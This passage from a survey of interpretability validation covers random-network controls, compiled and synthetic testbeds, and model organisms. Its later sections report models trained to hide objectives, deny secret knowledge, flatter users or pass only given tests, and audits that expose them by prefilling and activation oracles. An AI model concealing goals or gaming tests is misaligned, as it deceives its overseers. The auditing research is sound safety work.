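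For a circuit, one question might be how the output changes when someone removes a component. The researcher would report the estimate's uncertainty and test the estimate against stated rival explanations, for example that the layer only passes on information about which words are present. If several explanations do equally well, the uncertainty should be large.

This proposal makes validation less circular. Anyone can remove a component and record the output, so finding the true answers to such questions does not require a trusted interpretability method. But choosing the questions and the rivals still takes judgement, and the procedure cannot reject a mistake that none of the rivals represents.

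### Whether a random network is empty

People who trust sparse autoencoders can reply to Heap and colleagues that a random network is not empty, and Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so an embedding *x* may be a combination of a few features from a long list. Write this as *x* = D*z*, where *z* is a list of amounts, nearly all zero, and D holds the directions. A layer that multiplies by random weights W produces

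W*x* = (WD)*z*.

The amounts are the same and only the directions have changed. An autoencoder that recovers *z* from the random layer is correct, because the layer does contain that structure. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network and found that the output was fairly easy to write as a sparse combination even when the input was noise. Random networks may therefore add some structure as well as preserve it.

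This brings back the experimenter's regress. Researchers would have to know what a random network represents to tell a discovery about it from an error, and that is the kind of question they wanted the method to answer.

The reply is probably correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Nobody trained the random network, so whether or not it contains structure, nothing an autoencoder finds there can be the product of learning. If features from a random network and a trained one get the same score, the score cannot be evidence that the features were learned. The structure in the random network seems to depend on each word having a consistent embedding, because when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

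Probe researchers have faced a similar dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. In response, the paper questions the control task's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning random labels. If that assumption were true, the probe should learn them equally well from any activations.

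This objection has some merit, because activations do identify words, and a probe that can read a word's identity has part of what it needs to predict the word's random label. But the researchers doubted the control after their own probe had failed it, because they trusted their other test more. Collins described the same reasoning among physicists, who could reject a calibration if they were confident enough in the detector.

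Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results of Adebayo and colleagues' tests depend on the images used. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label may also be the most prominent, so maps for trained and random networks could both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects and trained one network to name the first and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the right object in each case, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient method also passed, so these tests gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

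This objection holds against the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. It does not defend the maps from the original experiments, which stayed almost the same after the network had lost everything it had learned. Yona and Greenfeld also needed more than a negative control to make their point. They designed the task so that they would know which object each network relied on.

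Another objection to randomising a network in stages is that a faithful map might change little after the first stage, when only the top layers are random and the lower ones still detect the edges and textures they learned to detect. This objection doesn't apply to the last stage, when every layer is random, because a map that still hasn't changed cannot reflect anything the network learned.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

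Suppose a researcher thinks a method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Suppose also that, on a network with nothing to find, a sound method wrongly reports a finding one time in 20 and an unsound one does so half the time. If the method reports a finding, her probability that it is sound falls from 0.5 to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.25), or about 0.09, because a sound method seldom makes this mistake. If it reports nothing, the probability rises only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.25), or about 0.66, because an unsound method also reports nothing half the time.

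How much a failure should lower her trust in the method depends on how confident she is that the network is empty. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the random network contains what the method looks for, and that a sound method would then find it nine times in ten. A sound method would now report a finding with probability 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475, almost as often as an unsound one. A failure would therefore lower her trust only from 0.50 to 0.49.

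She can restore most of the test's value by claiming only that a random network contains no learned sparse structure. This is certain, even though the network may well contain some sparse structure. A method or score that cannot distinguish random networks from trained ones therefore doesn't support claims about learning, even if it describes the activations accurately.

Researchers have no similar way to strengthen the evidence from a pass. A method that always reported "nothing" would pass every negative control, and so would one that responded to training but described training's effects wrongly. To rule these out, researchers need networks that contain something to find, and they need to know what it is.

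## Networks whose mechanism is known by construction

Researchers can know what a network contains if they put it there themselves. They can then check a method's answer against what they put there, without relying on another interpretability method. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research without such networks to designing a microscope lens with no familiar object to test it on.

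### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr is a compiler that translates human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream and add to it.

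Programmers write for Tracr in RASP, a small language whose operations match a transformer's layers. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, as an attention layer does. The main example program of Lindner and colleagues computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It sets a variable, is_x, to 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other letter, then averages is_x over all positions up to and including the current one. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

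Tracr turns this program into a network in six steps.

1. It draws the program as a graph. The letters lead to is_x, and is_x and the position numbers lead to the output.
2. It lists the values each variable can take, which it can do because the alphabet and the length of the text are limited.
3. It translates each operation into a block designed by hand. Here is_x becomes an MLP, and the averaging becomes an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer.
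4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, so is_x goes into the first MLP and the averaging into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
6. It writes the result as ordinary weight matrices.

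The finished network keeps 14 numbers for each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer.

### Marking a proposed circuit

This network has six points: the input, attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2 and the output. Information can flow directly from each point to any later one, so there are 15 possible connections. The program uses four of them. Suppose a method returns a circuit with five connections.

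| Connection | True circuit | Proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP 1 | yes | yes |
| MLP 1 → attention 2 | yes | yes |
| Attention 2 → output | yes | yes |
| Input → attention 2 | yes | no |
| Input → output | no | yes |
| MLP 1 → output | no | yes |
| The other nine | no | no |

Precision is the share of proposed connections that are correct, here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of true connections that the method found, here 3/4 or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The missing connection carries the position numbers, so someone relying on the proposed circuit would learn that the network averages is_x but not that it averages only over the letters so far.

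The same proposal would score perfectly if the researchers scored only its layers, because MLP 1 and attention 2 are the two layers that perform the computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns of a similar problem in tests that run a circuit by itself. Most studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, even those the method did not select. In the example, this would restore the missing connection from the input to attention 2, and the circuit would work perfectly.

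Many methods score each connection instead of giving a yes or no, so the circuit depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by calculating the AUROC, which here is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false connection, in which the method ranks the true one higher. Suppose the four true connections rank first, second, fourth and seventh. There are 4 × 11 = 44 such pairs, and the method orders 40 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.91. Yet the top five connections could be exactly the circuit proposed above, two of whose connections are false.

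### Training a network to follow a circuit

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. In the example, someone could identify MLP 1 and attention 2 just by listing the layers with nonzero weights.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to carry out compiled programs. They assigned each part of the program to a component of the new network and adjusted the weights to meet three requirements:

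- The network gives the same answers as the program.
- When the researchers replace an assigned component's activation with its value from another input, the output changes as the program's output would.
- When they do this to a component with no assigned part, the output stays the same.

Suppose researchers run the letter-counting network on "xacx" but replace the activation that stands for is_x with the value it has when the input is "aaxa". With the same replacement, the program would give 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the network should too. If they instead replace the activation of a component that isn't assigned to any variable in the program, the network should still give its usual output for "xacx", which is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

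Earlier researchers had trained networks without the third requirement. When Gupta and colleagues did the same for comparison, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output, so the circuit was not the whole mechanism. With the requirement, these components had almost no effect. Compared with compiled networks, the new networks also had weight distributions much closer to those of ordinary trained networks.

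InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. But this kind of training does not always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying it to 30 further compiled programs and keeping the eight that passed a check. A benchmark built this way may therefore favour programs that a transformer can easily learn in the prescribed form.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of their networks, using AUROC.

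| Method | How it judges a component or connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time, working back from the output | Best, tied with EAP with integrated gradients |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Estimates all effects from gradients averaged over several points | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections it can switch off | Worse than ACDC |
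| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components it can switch off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| EAP | Estimates all effects from gradients at one point | Worse than ACDC |

Earlier tests had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Those tests relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the hand-found circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. One MLP that the original study had not examined changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Errors in the hand-found circuits may therefore have hidden a real difference between the methods.

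Another explanation may be that InterpBench exaggerated the difference. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were unusually small in these networks, perhaps because training had continued until the networks passed every replacement test. The small gradients could handicap the method on these networks but not on an ordinary one. They do not handicap every gradient-based method, though, since EAP with integrated gradients did as well as ACDC.

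The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark followed in 2025 and uses both constructed and ordinary language models. For networks without a known circuit, researchers have to use other scores. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes two from this benchmark: how well a circuit preserves performance on the task, and how closely it matches the full model's behaviour. Both are useful, but more than one circuit may score well on them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

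### Synthetic activations with a known list of features

InterpBench's networks each perform only one small task, so they have too few features to test a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from a chosen list of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 features. Each feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation adds together an average of about 34 features in varying amounts.

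They tried to make the data realistic. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, as a picture can show a golden retriever only if it shows a dog. The directions also overlap, because 768 dimensions cannot hold 16,384 directions at right angles to one another. Researchers call this overlap superposition and think it is common in real networks.

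Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs of autoencoder, each with 4,096 learned features, and tested whether each learned feature was active when its closest true feature was. The Matryoshka design did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Its training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages the autoencoder to learn general concepts first. Ordinary probes trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

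The design that reconstructed activations best, Matching Pursuit, was poor at recovering features. It picks features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true directions overlap more, its reconstructions improved while its features moved further from the true ones. On a real network, someone who judged autoencoders by reconstruction would have chosen this design with no sign that its features were wrong.

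Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When every feature was equally common, the TopK design, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The Matryoshka design and two others recovered almost none, although they reproduced about two-thirds of the activations' variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, and all four found mainly the most common features.

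The Matryoshka design therefore came first in one synthetic test and failed in the other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the design, found that its best scores on networks trained to play chess were about the same as those of four other designs.

| Testbed | True features | Best design | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 in 768 dimensions | Matryoshka | F1 of about 0.88 |
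| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | TopK, 99.9% recovered | Almost none recovered |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | TopK, 43% recovered | 7–9% recovered |
| Chess network | Chosen properties of the board | No clear winner | No clear advantage |

The Matryoshka design suits hierarchical features, and Korznikov and colleagues' features had no hierarchy, which might explain the different results. But the design kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of their hierarchies. They tested a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over many inputs, not the original design, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other about which design is best.

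The scoring also differs. SynthSAEBench averages over the autoencoder's own 4,096 directions, so missing the other 12,288 features doesn't lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues count how many of all the true features the autoencoder found. Their features are also harder to separate. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, while a rough calculation for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions gives about 0.35. Anyone claiming that one design recovers more true features than another therefore needs to specify how many features there are, how much they overlap, and which ones count toward the score.

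### Testing the usual scores

Known features also let researchers test the scores they use when the true features are unknown. SAEBench is the standard collection of such scores for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench's data and compared their rankings on three of these scores with their ranking by how closely their directions matched the true ones. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

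| Score | What it measures | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few features identify a concept | +0.48 to +0.87, depending on the task and the number of features |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's features leaves similar concepts intact | −0.03 when removing 10 features, +0.60 when removing 500 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing one concept's features corrects a probe that confuses it with another | +0.65 when removing 10 features, −0.64 when removing 500 |

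Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of removing only 10 features. Sparse probing was better but had trouble distinguishing good autoencoders from one another. At one common setting, nearly all of them identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

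The verdict on spurious correlation removal depends heavily on the testbed. When Chanin changed the synthetic data in reasonable ways, the score's correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, so a defender of the score could blame the data. But Chanin also tested the score without synthetic data, using autoencoders he trained on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. With 500 features removed, both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder was better than a trained one.

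Using SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defended their synthetic data partly by observing that the Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit designs performed on it much as they did in SAEBench. Like Regnault's reliance on mercury thermometers, this dependence is limited, because the synthetic data also has support from outside SAEBench. Labelled probes beat autoencoders on real language models too, for example, and the scores that SynthSAEBench discredits also failed on Gemma.

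### Board games as answer keys

Synthetic activations do not come from a trained network. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used networks trained to predict chess or Othello moves from written lists of moves. The networks' input did not include the board, but the rules determine where every piece is after each move. Researchers can therefore label any position automatically with facts such as "there is a knight on f3", and check whether an autoencoder has a feature for each fact.

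Karvonen and colleagues used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the feature that best predicts each fact and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they collected every feature that is right at least 95 per cent of the time when it indicates a fact. They then predicted that the fact was true whenever any of those features was active, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

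Coverage and board reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and four features each detect it in a different 100 of these, perhaps because each also requires a bishop on a particular square. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.40. Together, the four features detect the knight in all 400 positions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which reviews the study, reports that the best chess autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction. The autoencoders recovered less of the board than linear probes trained with the labels.

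A negative control in the review makes the 0.85 less impressive. In the network's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, autoencoders still scored 0.52 when the researchers counted pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay there for much of a game, so guessing their positions doesn't require tracking the board.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may not represent the fact at all. Karvonen and colleagues also tested 15 strategic concepts, such as whether a piece is pinned. Even linear probes scored below 0.95 on six of these, and the autoencoders did worst on the same six. Although the rules of chess determine whether a piece is pinned, they can't be used to check whether the network represents this.

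The evidence is better for the Othello board itself. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear probe read the contents of each square with 99.4 per cent accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions the probe had used, a newly trained probe was only 33 per cent accurate, which is chance for three possible answers. They concluded that the network has only one representation of the board, although their test could not detect a representation that a linear probe cannot read. Earlier work showed that changing the board representation changes the network's moves. The answer key for autoencoders therefore relies on probes and causal interventions, but researchers can check the probes against the rules of the game.

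### What the builders may not know

A network may carry out a program in a way its builders did not intend. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to use a smaller residual stream. The letter-counting network still worked with six numbers per position instead of 14. A network for sorting numbers also remained almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer closely matched the original's. The compiled version had a separate direction for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to represent the place by the size of a single number. Without comparing the two networks layer by layer, the researchers would have marked an interpretability method wrong for correctly reporting this.

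InterpBench's circuits may also be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks so that replacing activations outside the circuit with those from another input would not affect the output. Replacing them with their averages had almost no effect either, but setting them to zero sometimes did. In one network, half the components outside the circuit changed at least 75 per cent of the answers when set to zero. A likely reason is that these components add a constant amount, which is still present when their activations come from another input but is lost when they are set to zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test. Whether a component that always adds the same amount is part of the mechanism depends on how one defines a mechanism.

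Every testbed is built on assumptions about what mechanisms or features are like. Tracr and InterpBench assume that a mechanism consists of attention heads and MLPs, each with a distinct role. SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction, although some features in real networks may need several dimensions. A method can do well on such networks because it relies on the same assumptions. Collins's objection to surrogate signals applies here, since a planted mechanism may not affect a method the way a learned one would.

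Builders can reduce this worry by varying the properties they know about. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how common their features were, how strongly they correlated and how much their strength varied, and the main ranking of designs mostly held. However, when feature strengths varied widely, the oldest design matched the true directions best. They acknowledge that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include.

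A public answer key also lets developers tune their methods to it. With compiled networks, for example, they could look for nonzero weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a model on known circuits so that it can find circuits in new networks. The paper keeps related cases together when dividing the data, so that close relatives of a test case don't appear in training. This guards against memorising particular programs, but the model could still learn features that all networks of this kind share.

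### What failure on an easy case is worth

The builders of these testbeds accept many of these limits and make modest claims for the tests. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in a small network with one task will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue similarly that sparse autoencoders are designed for features that are directions, so a design that fails when the features are directions by construction is very unlikely to work on a real network.

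This argument is good if the test is easier than a real network in every way that matters to the method. InterpBench's networks are small, but their small gradients may make them harder for some methods. Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 features may overlap more than those of a real language model, so the Matryoshka design's failure there is weaker evidence than it first appears. SynthSAEBench seems a fairer test. It estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, and labelled probes succeed on it, which shows that the information is present. The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 is therefore probably a real weakness of the autoencoders.

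Passing InterpBench is weaker evidence about a method than failing it. Each InterpBench network runs one small program, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. A method that can isolate a single program may fail when hundreds overlap.

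## Models trained to have a known hidden trait

Researchers can also build a known answer into an ordinary language model, which can do far more than a compiled network. They finetune the model, continuing its training on new examples until it acquires a trait they have chosen. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

Researchers who train a model to have a hidden trait know less about how it works than they would with a compiled network. They know what data they used and can check that the model behaves as intended, but they did not choose which components produce the behaviour. Such a model organism can therefore show whether a method detects the trait, but not whether the method describes the mechanism correctly.

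### Planted cues and trojans

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers. A classifier may learn to recognise an illness from a spurious cue, such as a tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays, that has nothing to do with the illness. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added such cues to training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested attribution methods, methods that look for a named concept, and methods that rank training images by their influence on an output.

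These methods were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag will notice a bright spot over it on a heat map, so a test whose users know the cue is weak evidence that they could have discovered it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing methods whose explanations take different forms.

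A trojan is a response planted in a model and set off by a trigger. For example, a small patch can make a classifier mislabel any picture containing it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed finding trojans as a test of interpretability tools, because these tools had rarely uncovered bugs that nobody already knew about. Researchers may have no pictures containing the trigger, in which case they cannot find it by studying the network's mistakes on a test set.

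Their benchmark had 12 trojans of three types, and 16 attribution tools did poorly on it. They also tested feature synthesis, which generates new images that strongly affect the network. People used these images to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test, but even with the better methods they were right less than half the time on average.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues applied the idea to a language model's aims in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that sparse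 autoencoders were one of several techniques in the exercise, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

Like LIGO's blind injections, this exercise tested the investigators as well as their instruments. But four teams and one model are too few to measure how much the autoencoders helped beyond what the teams could learn by questioning the model. A team also cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

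### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability tools with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They trained three families of models to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it.

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever using it.
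- The User Gender models give advice suited to a man or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender.
- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but will not reveal it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It read a question and the trained model's answer, with or without the output of a tool, and guessed the secret. One tool was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them.

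On ordinary questions, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a negative control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before the finetuning. These readings didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools had therefore detected something that the finetuning added.

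The tools did worse when the auditor asked for the secret directly. They still helped with User Gender and Secret Side Constraint, but a black-box method called prefilling worked much better. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling and a similar method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on both families. No method did well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret internally, in which case its activations may not contain the secret.

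### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more traits, training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to stop. They trained some only to imitate replies that reveal nothing, and others with KTO, a method that also penalises disclosure. With two ways to plant each behaviour and two ways to suppress disclosure, they produced 56 models.

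An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs for each combination of model and tools. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best additions were all black-box tools, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent when the target model continued plain text, 53.2 per cent when the target wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6 per cent with prefilling.

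The average effect of the five interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change from conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

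The tools made a large difference in some cases. One model trained on documents was sceptical about regulating AI only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations. It found it in 15 by prefilling with varied prompts. No interpretability tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to staff of the AI company Anthropic. The agent found that behaviour in nearly every run once it had the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

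A low score may be due to the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A tool can also distract the agent. Steering a model towards honesty, by adding a direction to its activations, led the model to admit to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

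AuditBench does not measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The answer key is also incomplete because the researchers did not remove quirks that Llama already had, so the scoring counts a correct report of one as a mistake. To score such reports fairly, researchers would need to know the original model's unplanned traits, which are what they want audits to find.

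### Instruments trained on known answers

Activation oracles are language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples whose answers they knew without using an interpretability method. Some questions were about the target model's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were about whether a review was positive, or which words came before or after the text that produced the activations.

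To show the oracle an activation **v**, the researchers put a placeholder in its prompt and change the oracle's own activation **h** at that position to

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v**/|**v**|.

This adds **v** after rescaling it to the same length as **h**, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

Users also rely on an oracle to answer other kinds of question correctly, much as they rely on a thermometer between its fixed points. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on finetuned models, although the oracle's training had included no activations from such models. The oracle named the secret word in 21 per cent of Taboo trials, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. On Secret Side Constraint it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three families of secret-keeping models.

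*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer by reconstructing the text from the activations, without reading anything else about the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by finetuning models on facts about 100 fictional people. They took activations from a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food, which the prompt did not mention. Oracles for open models answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent before oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

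These oracles can therefore read some information that is not in the text, but most of their answers in this test were wrong. They also answer when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

### The traces of narrow finetuning

These tests would be misleading if finetuning made a planted trait easier to detect than a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it often does. They ran 33 finetuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted traits. At each of the first five tokens they calculated the average difference

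**δ** = **h**(finetuned) − **h**(original).

They then inserted **δ** into a simple prompt to see which words the model would predict, a technique called Patchscope. They also added **δ** to the finetuned model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained to express a love of cats, Patchscope produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With **δ** added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cat coffee.

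An AI agent that had these readings and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad subject of the finetuning for 91 per cent of the organisms. With the readings and no questions, the agent still did so for 82 per cent. An agent with 50 questions but no readings did so for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always assigning a higher probability to text about baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along **δ** with its value from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the finetuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad finetuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

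A tool that does well on these model organisms may therefore be detecting the constant trace left by training on a narrow dataset. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier version of their experiments, where interpretability tools were unrealistically effective on Taboo. They then retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret. After that, no tool reliably revealed the Taboo words on direct questions.

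Minder and colleagues also recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. One unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts greatly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. But mixing can also weaken the trait itself, so a tool may fail because there is less of the trait to find. In one Llama model, mixing noticeably reduced how well the model absorbed the false facts.

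### The same trait planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for the strength of the trait. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often. Nearly all the versions were within six percentage points of the reference version.

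In their most realistic method, the researchers changed some of the data that OLMo's developers had used to turn it into an assistant, then repeated that stage of training with the altered data. This way, the model acquired the quirk along with its ordinary behaviour. These versions were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering. The researchers also used distillation, training new models to imitate the outputs of the ones with quirks. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1 per cent in models that had learned it directly.

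Mixing in unrelated data was less effective here than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using the oracle, the quirk became clearly harder to read in two and easier in two, and stayed about as readable in the other four. No training method consistently produced the most readable models across quirks, tools and base models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation.

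A tool's score on a model organism therefore depends heavily on how the organism was made. The results also suggest that a model is not necessarily more realistic because its quirk is harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled models as difficult tests that are easy to make, but a natural trait could be easier to find than a distilled one.

Finetuning can also make a trait harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined published organisms that could no longer hold a normal conversation or explain their answers. They retrained 80 of them by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the models' general ability, and the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most ability. Among the quirk models of Szablewski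 and colleagues, the logit lens also did better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Making a model organism more like an ordinary model does not always make its trait harder to read. Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased medical answers, then tried to detect the bias with a variant of the logit lens. The method detected more of the bias in racially biased models that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation +0.49), but less in gender-biased models that had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, and the two tests measure different abilities.

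Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because it changed the style of their models' written reasoning. They prefer to average the weights of the finetuned and original models,

W = (1 − *q*)W(original) + *q*W(finetuned),

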